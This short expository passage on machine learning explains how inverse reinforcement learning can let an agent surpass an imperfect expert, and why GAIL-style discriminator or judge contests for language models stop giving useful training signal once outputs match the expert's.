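In principle, IRL can produce an agent that outperforms its expert. If the traveller sometimes takes the detour by mistake, a planner with her true reward will do better than she does. But the learner must infer that reward correctly and recognise her mistakes as mistakes. The contests for language models are used for an easier goal, making the model's answers indistinguishable from the expert's. Once the judge can't tell them apart, its scores, like those of GAIL's discriminator, no longer show how to improve the model. Comparisons remain useful beyond that point as long as people can tell which result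 is better, and a reliable automatic check remains useful even after they can't.
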